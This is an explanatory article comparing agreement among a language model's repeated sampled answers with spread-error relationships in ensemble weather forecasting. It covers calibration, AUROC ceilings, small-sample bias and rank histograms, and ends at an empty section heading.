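# Disagreement among a language model's sampled answers as a predictor of error, compared with ensemble weather forecasting

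## What are an ensemble, its spread and its error?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually pick their words partly at random, so asking the same model one question ten times can produce several different answers. Sometimes all ten match, and many systems are already built on the assumption that the answer can then be trusted. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes developers using agreement among samples to decide which questions to send to a more expensive model and when to withhold an answer. It also describes them using agreement among several models to decide whether to accept a grade those models have given to another system's work.

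Weather forecasters have worked on a numerical version of this problem for longer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts in 1979 with no estimate of their uncertainty. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* dates its first ensemble forecasts to 1992. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same case, and each forecast is a member. For a language model, the members are the sampled answers to one question.

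### Why weather centres run many forecasts of the same day

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two almost identical starting states can develop into quite different weather within days. Nobody can observe the starting state in every detail, so a single forecast begins from a best guess and may end up far from what happens. In *What is an ensemble forecast?*, Britain's Met Office describes running the same computer model several times from starting conditions that differ slightly, in line with the known uncertainty in the observations. The designers aim to make the resulting forecasts, called members, all equally likely, and ideally the real weather would look like one more member. When the members are similar, forecasters have more confidence in the result.

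ECMWF now runs 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed "control" four times a day on a grid of about 9 km. Two of the daily runs reach 15 days ahead. The perturbed members differ from the control in their starting states and in the model's physics. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, each perturbed member is on average less accurate than the control. ECMWF accepts the lower accuracy because a single forecast, however good, gives no estimate of its uncertainty.

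### Mean, spread and error

The five members of an ensemble might forecast tomorrow's noon temperature as 17, 18, 18, 20 and 22 °C. The ensemble mean is the average of these forecasts, 19 °C.

Spread measures how much the members differ. ECMWF uses the standard deviation about the ensemble mean. Here the members differ from the mean by −2, −1, −1, +1 and +3 °C, and the squares of these differences add up to 16. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives 1.8 °C. Dividing by four, the usual correction when the mean comes from the same few members, gives 2.0 °C. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Ensemble spread* instead uses the average size of the differences from the mean, which is 1.6 °C here.

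The error of the ensemble mean is the difference between it and the observed value. If the thermometer reads 21.5 °C at noon, the ensemble mean was 2.5 °C too low. For a run of days, forecasters square each day's error, average the squares and take the square root, which gives the root mean square error. They then compare this with the spread. ECMWF's *ENS Mean and Spread* explains that, on average, a larger spread goes with a larger error of the mean, though any single forecast may by chance turn out good or bad. A tight ensemble that misses by 2.5 °C on one day therefore proves very little, because spread and error are linked only on average, over many cases.

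The mean works better for temperature, whose values tend to lie symmetrically around it, than for wind and rain. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* describes an ensemble in which every member contains a violent storm, each in a different place. Averaging the members produces a broad, shallow depression with weak winds, which no member forecast. Forecasters can avoid this by counting members instead of averaging them. In the temperature example, two of the five members exceed 19.5 °C, so the forecast probability of exceeding that temperature is 40%. Counting also works for answers in words, which can't be averaged.

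### How a language model produces its members

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. With the temperature T included, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) sets it out, the probability of token i is

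p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next position.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.86 (the paper gives a rougher 0.90). At temperature 2, the probabilities are 0.50 for "cat", 0.30 for "ball" and 0.19 for "car". Changing the temperature does not change the order of the three words.

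A temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned distribution unchanged (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A sampling decoder, by contrast, can select a less likely token, because every token keeps some positive probability (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

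Ten greedy runs of one question should give ten copies of one answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The spread of a language model's ensemble depends partly on the temperature, and raising it generally produces more disagreement from the same model. The main difference in how the two kinds of ensemble are built is that weather centres size their perturbations to match a measured uncertainty, while language model researchers have typically fixed the temperature by rule of thumb, as Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*.

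### Measuring disagreement among answers in words

Estimating confidence from repeated samples grew out of a method for raising accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models work through each problem many times and kept the most common final answer, which they called self-consistency. They noticed that accuracy rose with the share of samples that gave this answer, and suggested using that share to estimate uncertainty. Their method needed answers from a fixed set, such as numbers, that a program could match exactly. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) extended the idea to free text by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) then adapted it to models whose internal probabilities are hidden from the user, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language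 models using semantic entropy*.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Four runs return "Canberra", two "It's Canberra", one "The capital is Canberra", one "Sydney", one "It's Sydney" and one "Melbourne". The ten answers use six wordings but have only three meanings, with seven naming Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne.

Agreement is the share of samples that match the most common answer, here 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's underlying probabilities. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and other answers 10% of the time still has about a 35% chance of giving the first answer in all ten samples (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

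Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ in meaning. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The seven Canberra answers form 21 matching pairs and the two Sydney answers form one, which leaves 23 mismatched pairs, or 0.51 of the total. Of the measures for words, this one is closest to the forecasters' standard deviation. For any set of numbers, half the average squared difference between two members equals the square of the standard deviation. In the temperature example, the average squared difference is 8, and half of that is 4, the square of the 2.0 °C spread. Pairwise disagreement also averages over pairs, but it uses 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch instead of a squared difference in degrees.

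Semantic entropy is the entropy of the grouped answers:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in meaning group c. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it comes to 0.80. It is zero when all ten answers share one meaning, and 2.30 when all ten differ. Without the grouping step, the six wordings would give 1.61, twice as much, and most of the excess would come from the three different wordings of the Canberra answer. Entropy also registers how the minority divides. Had the three dissenting answers been Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, agreement would still be 0.7, but semantic entropy would rise to 0.94 and pairwise disagreement to 0.53.

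Farquhar and colleagues call this calculation from counts the discrete version. Their standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its sequence of tokens, adjusted for length because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. The two versions performed about equally well in their tests.

The result depends on the rule for grouping. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and they used a smaller language model trained to detect implication to judge this. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead uses distances between numerical representations of the answers. Either kind of rule can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, to which some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". Their procedure counted these as different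 meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Forecasters must also decide what counts as similar when they cluster ensemble members into a few typical weather patterns.

Error is simpler to define for a language model's answers than for temperature forecasts, but it is also coarser, because the majority answer, which takes the place of the ensemble mean, is either right or wrong. Researchers do not always score the majority answer. Farquhar and colleagues computed entropy from ten samples at a sampling temperature of 1, but judged accuracy on a separate answer drawn at 0.1. ECMWF warns its users against the equivalent step in weather forecasting, because the spread indicates the likely error of the ensemble mean but not that of the control forecast, even when the control lies in the middle of the ensemble. Lamb and colleagues found that confidence better predicted which answers were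 right when they took the final answer from the groups of samples that shared a meaning than when they drew it separately.

### Calibration and discrimination

An uncertainty score can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if its stated or implied probabilities match observed frequencies. ECMWF calls such forecasts "reliable" and gives the example of a 70% chance that the temperature will pass some threshold, which should happen in 70% of the cases with that forecast. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to language models, using the share of sampled answers in the largest group with the same meaning as the confidence. Among questions where that share is 0.7, the majority answer should be right 70% of the time. A score discriminates well if it separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever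 its scale.

Lamb and colleagues stress that neither property guarantees the other. Suppose a model gets six out of ten questions right, and two methods assign a confidence to each answer.

| | Confidence in the 6 right answers | Confidence in the 4 wrong answers | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 each | 0.8 each | No | Perfect |
| Method B | 0.6 each | 0.6 each | Yes | None |

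Method A ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but the answers it rates at 80% are never right. A user with some marked past answers could fix this by relabelling the method's two levels. Method B gives the correct overall success rate, but it gives all ten questions the same number, so it can't help a user choose which answers to check, even after relabelling.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Say three right answers have agreement of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. The wrong answer has lower agreement in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If we add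 a wrong answer on which all ten samples agree, it ties with one right answer and has higher agreement than the other two, so the AUROC drops to 0.61. Semantic entropy doesn't detect this error either, because ten identical answers have an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address errors a model makes consistently.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect poor calibration. Researchers check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort questions into bins by confidence and plot the fraction of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If 200 questions have agreement near 0.7 but the majority answer is right on only 100 of them, the point falls at 0.5, well below the diagonal, and the model is overconfident in that range. The expected calibration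 error is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of questions in each bin.

Reading agreement as a probability in such a diagram requires care, because its lowest possible value depends on the question. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with four options ten times, at least three answers must match, so agreement cannot fall below 0.3 even if the model picks at random. On AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, ten random guesses would nearly always all differ, giving an agreement of 0.1. Ding, who studied both kinds of test, therefore treats agreement as a score that needs checking against results, not as a probability in itself.

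## How well can spread predict error when an ensemble is perfect?

A weak link between spread and error may mean that an ensemble is faulty, or it may be the strongest link any ensemble could show. To find out which, forecasters calculate how strong the link would be for a perfect ensemble and compare real ensembles with that. Most of the calculation also applies to sampled answers.

### A truth that behaves like one more member

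Forecasters call an ensemble perfect if its members are exchangeable with the truth. *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) defines exchangeability using the joint distribution of the truth Y and the members X₁ to Xₙ, which gives the probability of each combination of their values over many forecasts. The n + 1 quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves this distribution unchanged. For example, a list might give five members and the observed value for each of a thousand days, with each day's six values shuffled and unlabeled. If the ensemble is exchangeable with the truth, nobody can pick out the observations better than by guessing.

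Exchangeable members can be strongly correlated with one another and with the truth. Over a season they usually are, because the members' temperatures and the observed temperature are all low on cold days. For means, variances and covariances, Dirkson and Buehner reduce exchangeability to three conditions. Over many cases, each member must have the same mean as the truth and the same variance, and the covariance between two members must equal the covariance between a member and the truth. If all the members share an error that changes from day to day, the ensemble violates the covariance condition, because its members covary more strongly with one another than with the truth.

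### How far the ensemble mean should miss

Exchangeability fixes the average size of the error. Let V be the expected ensemble variance, computed with n − 1 in the denominator. Half the average squared difference between two members equals the variance, so the expected squared difference between two members is 2V. If the truth is just one more member, the expected squared difference between a member and the truth is also 2V. For any single forecast, simple algebra splits the average squared miss of the members into two parts:

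(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − y)² = (x̄ − y)² + (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The left side has expectation 2V. The last term is the scatter of the members around their own mean, with expectation V(n − 1)/n. Subtracting it leaves the expected squared error of the ensemble mean:

E[(x̄ − y)²] = 2V − V(n − 1)/n = V(n + 1)/n

With ten members and a variance of 4, a single member has an expected squared error of 8. Subtracting 3.6, the members' average squared distance from their mean, leaves 4.4 for the ensemble mean. This corresponds to a typical error of 2.1 °C, against a spread of 2.0 °C. The squared error exceeds the variance by 0.4 because the average of only ten members is not exactly at the centre of the distribution they come from. Averaging nearly halves the expected squared error of a single forecast. In *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, Hopson, Weiss and Webster put this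 gain first among the reasons for running an ensemble.

Leutbecher, in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, derives the same result from a narrower assumption, that members and truth are independent draws from one distribution. He advises forecasters to apply the corrections for ensemble size to ensembles of 20 members or fewer. In the example, someone who divided by ten instead of nine and also left out the factor (n + 1)/n would compare a variance of 3.6 with a squared error of 4.4 and conclude that a perfect ensemble had 18% too little variance.

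The equality holds for variances, so a forecaster who wants the typical spread over a season has to average the variances and then take the square root, as Fortin and colleagues argued in 2014. Suppose a large, perfect ensemble has a spread of 1 °C on half the days and 3 °C on the other half. The average variance is 5, and its square root, 2.24 °C, matches the root mean square error. The average of the standard deviations is only 2 °C, and comparing that with the error would again wrongly suggest that the ensemble has too little spread.

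An ensemble can pass this test on average and still be of little use from day to day, and it can even pass when several faults cancel out. If the ensemble in the example had its 1 °C spread on the days when the typical error was 3 °C, the season's totals would still agree. *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles*, a University of Washington thesis, therefore sets a stricter standard for a perfect relationship, requiring the ensemble variance to equal the variance of the ensemble mean's errors within every class of spread.

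### Why single errors stay hard to predict

Even an ensemble that meets the stricter standard predicts individual errors poorly. The spread sets the width of the error distribution, and each day's error is a single draw from it. The American Meteorological Society's entry *Spread skill correlation* gives this as the reason the correlation between spread and error may be low in a perfect model. If errors follow a normal distribution and the spread is 2 °C, the mean will be within 1 °C of the truth on 38% of days and off by more than 4 °C on about 5%. If one day has a spread of 1 °C and another has a spread of 2 °C, the forecast with the smaller spread will still have the larger error about 30% of the time.

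*A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes that a prediction of the error should be a probability distribution, since a single expected value leaves out too much variation.

Many forecasters have nonetheless summarized the relationship as a correlation between the spread σ and the absolute error of the mean, |e|. In 1993 the meteorologist P. L. Houtekamer calculated how high that correlation could be. In his model, which Grimit and Mass later extended in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, the logarithm of the day's spread comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation β. The day's error then comes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is that spread. The parameter β therefore measures how much the spread varies from day to day. On about two days in three, the spread is within a factor of exp(β) of its typical value.

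To find the ceiling, write |e| = σ|Z|, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of σ. The average of |Z| is √(2/π), about 0.80, and the average of Z² is 1. It follows that

Cov(σ, |e|) = √(2/π) Var(σ)

Var(|e|) = E[σ²] − (2/π) E[σ]²

The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

ρ² = (2/π) Var(σ) / (E[σ²] − (2/π) E[σ]²)

For a lognormal spread, the ratio of E[σ]² to E[σ²] is exp(−β²). Dividing the top and bottom by E[σ²] gives

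ρ² = (2/π)(1 − exp(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π) exp(−β²))

| β | Spread on two days in three, relative to its typical value | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 to 1.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 0.72 |
| no limit | any | 0.80 |

Grimit and Mass put β for real weather ensembles at 0.3 to 0.5, so a correlation of 0.4 may be close to the best possible, even though it looks mediocre. In the model, the number of members is unlimited. With few members, the highest possible correlation is lower because the forecaster has only a rough estimate of σ.

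Hopson and colleagues found the upper limit on the correlation between spread and error for one real system without assuming a particular distribution. They took ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin and treated a randomly chosen member as the observed rain, which makes the ensemble perfect by construction. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, depending on how far ahead the forecast reached, and were lower when the actual rainfall was used. Correlating the variance with the squared error instead lowers the theoretical limit from √(2/π) to √(1/3), or 0.58. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) argues that the raw correlation conflates the quality of the ensemble with the stability of the system it forecasts, and proposes judging the correlation against its theoretical limit.

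### When spread is worth looking at

Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, used this kind of reasoning to make three predictions. Even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and skill. The correlation should be higher in places where the spread varies more from day to day. The spread should be most useful when it is much larger or much smaller than usual for the place.

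The formula already contains the first two. If the spread were the same every day, β would be zero and so would the correlation, however accurate the spread was. How much the spread varies also depends on location. For *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*, researchers at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, ran a simplified atmospheric model over 21 years of observed winds. For three-day forecasts, β was highest over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic. Their map shades the areas where β exceeds 0.28. At 0.28, the highest possible correlation is still only 0.34.

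Grimit and Mass tested the third prediction with 10,000 simulated forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble, setting β to 0.5. They sorted the forecasts by spread and measured how much the ensemble improved on a prediction that used the same error distribution every day. The improvement was largest for very small and very large spreads and tended to be smallest in the middle, because on a day with average spread the ensemble implies roughly the error distribution a forecaster would have assumed without it.

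Knowing the correct spread each day can improve a forecast only slightly. Leutbecher compared two ideal forecasts with the same mean. One had exactly the right variance each day and the other always used the long-run average. When the true variance ranged evenly from almost zero to twice its average, the first forecast was only about 3% better on the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. He equated this with 1.5 hours of extra lead time. The gain was about 7 hours under a logarithmic score, which penalises overconfidence more heavily. The reported value of spread therefore depends a good deal on how heavily the score penalises overconfidence.

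The relationship between spread and error is much clearer when days with similar spread are grouped, because the average size of many errors shows how wide their distribution is. In *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble*, Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues simulated 100,000 forecasts from a perfect 20-member ensemble, sorted them by ensemble variance and put them in groups of 1,000. Across the groups, ensemble variance explained about 94% of the variation in error variance. But the fitted line had a slope of about 0.72, below the slope of 1 that one might expect from a perfect ensemble.

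The cause is the small number of members. A variance estimated from 20 members is partly luck, and the groups with the highest estimates include many days on which the members scattered widely by chance. On those days the errors are smaller than the measured spread suggests, and in the groups with the lowest estimates they are larger. Kolczynski and colleagues fitted a relation to their simulations that implies a slope of about 0.53 for ten members and 0.96 for 200. They recommend correcting the variance of even a perfect ensemble unless it has several hundred members, which is more samples than most users of language models draw per question.

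### From temperatures to answers in words

Grimit and Mass also simulated categorical forecasts, dividing the range of possible values into ten equally likely bins and counting a forecast as a success if the truth fell in the predicted bin. Their measures included the entropy of the bins and the share of members in the fullest bin, which is the same quantity as agreement among sampled answers. They scored each measure by how much it improved predictions of success compared with always predicting the average success rate. Agreement gave an improvement of 10.3%, entropy 9.5% and variance only 2.5%, while using the ensemble's full distribution gave 16.4%. Agreement is therefore a reasonable measure when a forecast can only be right or wrong, though even a perfect ensemble leaves most of the outcome unpredicted.

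The spread-error equality has a simple counterpart for categories. Let X and X′ be two sampled answers to a question and Y the right answer. If all three are exchangeable, swapping X′ for Y changes no probabilities, so

P(X ≠ X′) = P(X ≠ Y)

The left side is the expected pairwise disagreement, and the right side is the error rate of a single sample. The same step gave 2V for both squared differences in the numerical case. The equation needs no correction for the number of samples.

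The capital of Australia is fixed, so when exchangeability is applied to a language model, the randomness comes from the choice of question. Consider all the questions on which a model gives one answer with probability 0.7, a second with 0.2 and a third with 0.1. Exchangeability requires the first answer to be right on 70% of them, the second on 20% and the third on 10%. Two samples then differ with probability 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46, and a single sample is wrong with the same probability. The most common answer is wrong only 30% of the time. Pairwise disagreement therefore overstates the error of a majority vote, much as the squared difference between two ensemble members overstates the squared error of the ensemble mean.

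Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found the equality in image classifiers. They trained the same network twice on the same pictures, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the pictures, and counted how often the two versions labelled new pictures differently. The disagreement could have been anything from zero to twice the error rate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks that differed only in their starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of new pictures and disagreed on 30.7%. When the two networks also learned from separate sets of pictures, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. The finding is attractive because disagreement can be counted without knowing the correct labels.

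Jiang and colleagues attribute the equality of disagreement and error to calibration. With two labels, two random members of an ensemble disagree with probability 2q(1 − q) on any picture to which the ensemble assigns label 0 with probability q. If the ensemble is calibrated, label 0 is correct for a fraction q of these pictures, and a random member gets them wrong with probability 1 − q. Label 1 is correct for the rest, which a random member gets wrong with probability q. The overall error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues add that the equality also holds for two labels drawn at random from the probabilities of one calibrated network. Sampling repeated answers from one language model is this kind of procedure.

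The proof requires more calibration than researchers usually check. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration of the top answer is not enough. Suppose a model answers every question in a set with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A is right on 60% of the questions, so the top answer is perfectly calibrated, but on the other 40% the model never gives the right answer. Two samples differ with probability 0.48, which is well below the error rate for a single sample, 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. For calibration to guarantee that disagreement equals error, the probabilities of the less common answers must also be right, at least when pooled over all answers that receive the same probability.

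Kirsch and Gal also reduce the proof to a line or two. Disagreement is the error rate a model should have if its own probabilities are correct, and calibration means that they are. Using the equality in practice is circular, because checking calibration on a new set of questions requires the labels that the method was meant to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

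Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption on 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included pictures on which the networks disagreed more, even among pictures like those in the training data. It was worse overall on a collection drawn partly from another source. Even so, the actual error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement. The equality may therefore hold roughly where the theory gives no reason to expect it, but it is hard to rely on there.

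The equality also does not hold for each individual picture. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which many pictures had more disagreement than error, many others had more error than disagreement, and the two groups cancelled out. Disagreement can therefore be quite a good estimate of a model's error rate on a whole set of questions and still be a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong.

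### The best AUROC that calibration allows

When calibration is perfect, discrimination (the ability to pick out the wrong answers) has a ceiling like Houtekamer's. Suppose a model's most common answer has probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half, and is correct exactly that often. The model is wrong on 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 25% overall. The less certain group contains 80% of the wrong answers but also 40% of the right ones.

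A randomly chosen wrong answer therefore has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. They tie with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. A user who knew only the model's exact probabilities could not achieve a higher AUROC.

The result depends on how much a model's confidence varies between questions, just as the correlation ceiling depends on β. All the models in the table below are perfectly calibrated and right 75% of the time.

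| Top probability, first half of questions | Top probability, second half | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

An AUROC of 0.70 therefore doesn't prove that the sampling was bad, and two models' AUROCs are hard to compare if they were measured on different sets of questions. A set that mixes trivial questions with nearly impossible ones will give a high AUROC almost automatically. Unlike tomorrow's temperature, which nobody can predict exactly, most test questions have a settled answer that a better-informed judge could look up. The ceiling therefore applies only to predictions of error made from a model's own answer probabilities, and predictions that use other evidence may exceed it.

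### Few samples exaggerate agreement

So far the probabilities have been known exactly. In practice a user sees five or ten samples, and agreement computed from so few is biased upwards. Take a question on which a model gives two answers with equal probability, so that the true top share is 0.50. Five samples can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, with probabilities 2/32, 10/32 and 20/32. The expected agreement is

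(2 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) / 32 = 0.69

The expected value drops to 0.62 with ten samples, 0.59 with 20 and 0.54 with 100. Semantic entropy has a corresponding downward bias, averaging 0.58 with five samples when the true value is 0.69. Pairwise disagreement is unbiased. The three splits give 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and their weighted average is exactly 0.50.

The bias can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a user draws five samples per question from the model with top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, then takes the majority answer. The results are as follows.

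| Agreement among five samples | Share of questions | Majority answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 34% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 56% |

Average agreement is 0.80, but only 71% of the majority answers are right. One in seven unanimous answers is wrong, even though the model's underlying probabilities are perfect. The AUROC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.66, because five samples are often too few to show which group a question belongs to. The same distortion occurs in weather forecasting, where Dirkson and Buehner note that small ensembles tilt a reliability diagram towards apparent overconfidence even when the members are exchangeable with the truth, and that the tilt is greatest when the weather is hard to predict.

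## What do rank histograms reveal, and can they be drawn for language models?

Comparing average spread with average error shows whether an ensemble has roughly the right amount of spread, but opposite faults can cancel in the averages. Forecasters therefore also record where the true value ranks among the members' forecasts in each case, and plot these ranks in a rank histogram. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, credits the idea to three groups who proposed it independently in 1996 and 1997. Rank histograms work only for values that can be ordered, such as temperatures and numerical answers, and not for answers in words.

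### Ten places for the truth

Suppose the nine members of an ensemble forecast noon temperatures of 14, 15, 15.5, 16, 17, 17.5, 18, 19 and 21 °C. The observed temperature can fall in ten places: below all the members, in one of the eight gaps between them, or above them all. An observed 18.4 °C is higher than seven members, so its rank is 8. To make a rank histogram, the forecaster repeats this for many days and draws a bar showing how often each rank occurs.

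If the truth is exchangeable with the nine members, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so each bar should hold about 10% of the days. The truth is then below every member on 10% of days and above every member on another 10%, so it falls outside the range of a calibrated ensemble 20% of the time. For n members the share is 2/(n + 1), which is about 4% for a 50-member ensemble. Likewise, the range of nine sampled answers from a perfectly calibrated language model would miss the truth 20% of the time.

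The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with an ensemble. Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, describe simulations by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who drew the truth from a normal distribution and the members from normal distributions with other means and standard deviations. The same kind of calculation for nine members gives these results:

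| Members' distribution, compared with the truth's | Truth below all nine | Truth above all nine | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Half the standard deviation | 24% | 24% | U |
| Twice the standard deviation | 2% | 2% | Dome |
| Mean too high by one standard deviation | 34% | 2% | Slope, highest on the left |

A forecast can have a flat histogram and still be inaccurate. *Rank Histogram*, a tutorial for the forecast-verification package scores, includes a calibrated forecaster whose predictions are worse than those of several uncalibrated ones. Someone who ignored the day's weather and drew nine temperatures at random from the long-run record for that date would also get a flat histogram.

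Even a perfect ensemble can produce an uneven histogram by chance. With 100 days and ten bars, each bar should hold ten days, give or take about three. Heinrich had more than 15 statisticians judge 432 histograms by eye and worked out how much unevenness they would accept. With 100 cases and more than nine bars, they would reject a perfect ensemble at least one time in three. Heinrich recommends using fewer bars when there are few cases.

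The cases should also be independent. In a simulation by Marzban and colleagues, reliable forecasts produced a clearly sloped rank histogram, which usually indicates bias, only because each value resembled the one before it. A language model's test set could mislead in the same way if many of its questions came from one template or depended on the same fact.

### What else can make a histogram flat or U-shaped

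Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. Suppose the members are half a standard deviation too warm on a third of days and half a standard deviation too cold on another third. On the remaining days they have no bias, but their standard deviation is 30% too large. Over the warm and cold days together, the true temperature falls in the end bars too often, and on the other days it falls there too rarely. With nine members, each end bar holds 10% of all days, the same share as for a reliable ensemble, even though this ensemble is either biased or too spread out every day.

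Pooling locations in one histogram can hide faults in the same way, because opposite biases at different locations can cancel. For this reason, *EnScale* (2025), which evaluates a machine-learning method for adding local detail to climate simulations, also draws a histogram for each location and averages their departures from flatness.

Hamill also warned that a U shape does not always mean too little spread, because conditional bias, which depends on the situation, can also produce one. If the members in the table were one standard deviation too warm on half the days and one too cold on the other half, each end bar would hold 18% of days, even though the spread would be correct every day. Adding spread would flatten the histogram but leave both biases in place.

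Errors in the observations have a similar effect. Suppose a nine-member ensemble is perfect, but the thermometer's random errors are as large as the ensemble's spread. A third of the readings, instead of a fifth, will then fall outside the ensemble's range, because the readings scatter more widely than the true temperatures. Adding random errors of the same size to the members before ranking would make the comparison fair.

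### Bias that passes for missing spread

A regional ensemble in China shows how large the effect of bias can be. In *Sensitivity of Ensemble Forecast Verification to Model Bias*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) checked the July 2016 forecasts of GRAPES-REPS, a 15-member system run by the China Meteorological Administration. In three-day forecasts of temperature about 5.5 km up, the ensemble mean had a typical error of 1.8 °C, and the spread was only 0.95 °C. A calibrated ensemble of this size should leave 12.5% of true values outside its range, but 34% fell outside. These results would usually be taken to mean that the ensemble had about half the spread it needed.

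The histogram, however, was L-shaped, with the truth mostly in the lowest ranks, because every member was too warm. In some places the ensemble mean's monthly average bias exceeded 2.5 °C, and a uniform bias of 1.5 °C could explain the whole gap between spread and error. Wang and colleagues estimated the bias at each location from the errors of roughly the previous 50 days and subtracted it from each member. This reduced the error but left the spread about the same. Before the correction, the error was 1.4 to 1.9 times the spread, depending on how far ahead the forecast reached. Afterwards, it was 1.0 to 1.3 times the spread. The histogram became almost flat, with close to 12.5% of truths outside the ensemble's range.

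As a check, they applied the same correction to high-altitude winds, which already had little bias, and the correction made little difference. They conclude that developers should reduce a model's bias instead of greatly increasing its spread. A wider ensemble would have covered more of the observed temperatures but would still have been centred on the wrong value.

After the correction, the spread was about right on average, but it was still only a weak indicator of where the forecast would go wrong. The correlation between spread and error across locations rose only from 0.31 to 0.35.

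Repeated samples from a language model can share a bias too. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) points out that every sample comes from the same model, so a systematic mistake appears in all of them and averaging does not remove it.

### Faulty ensembles that pass both tests

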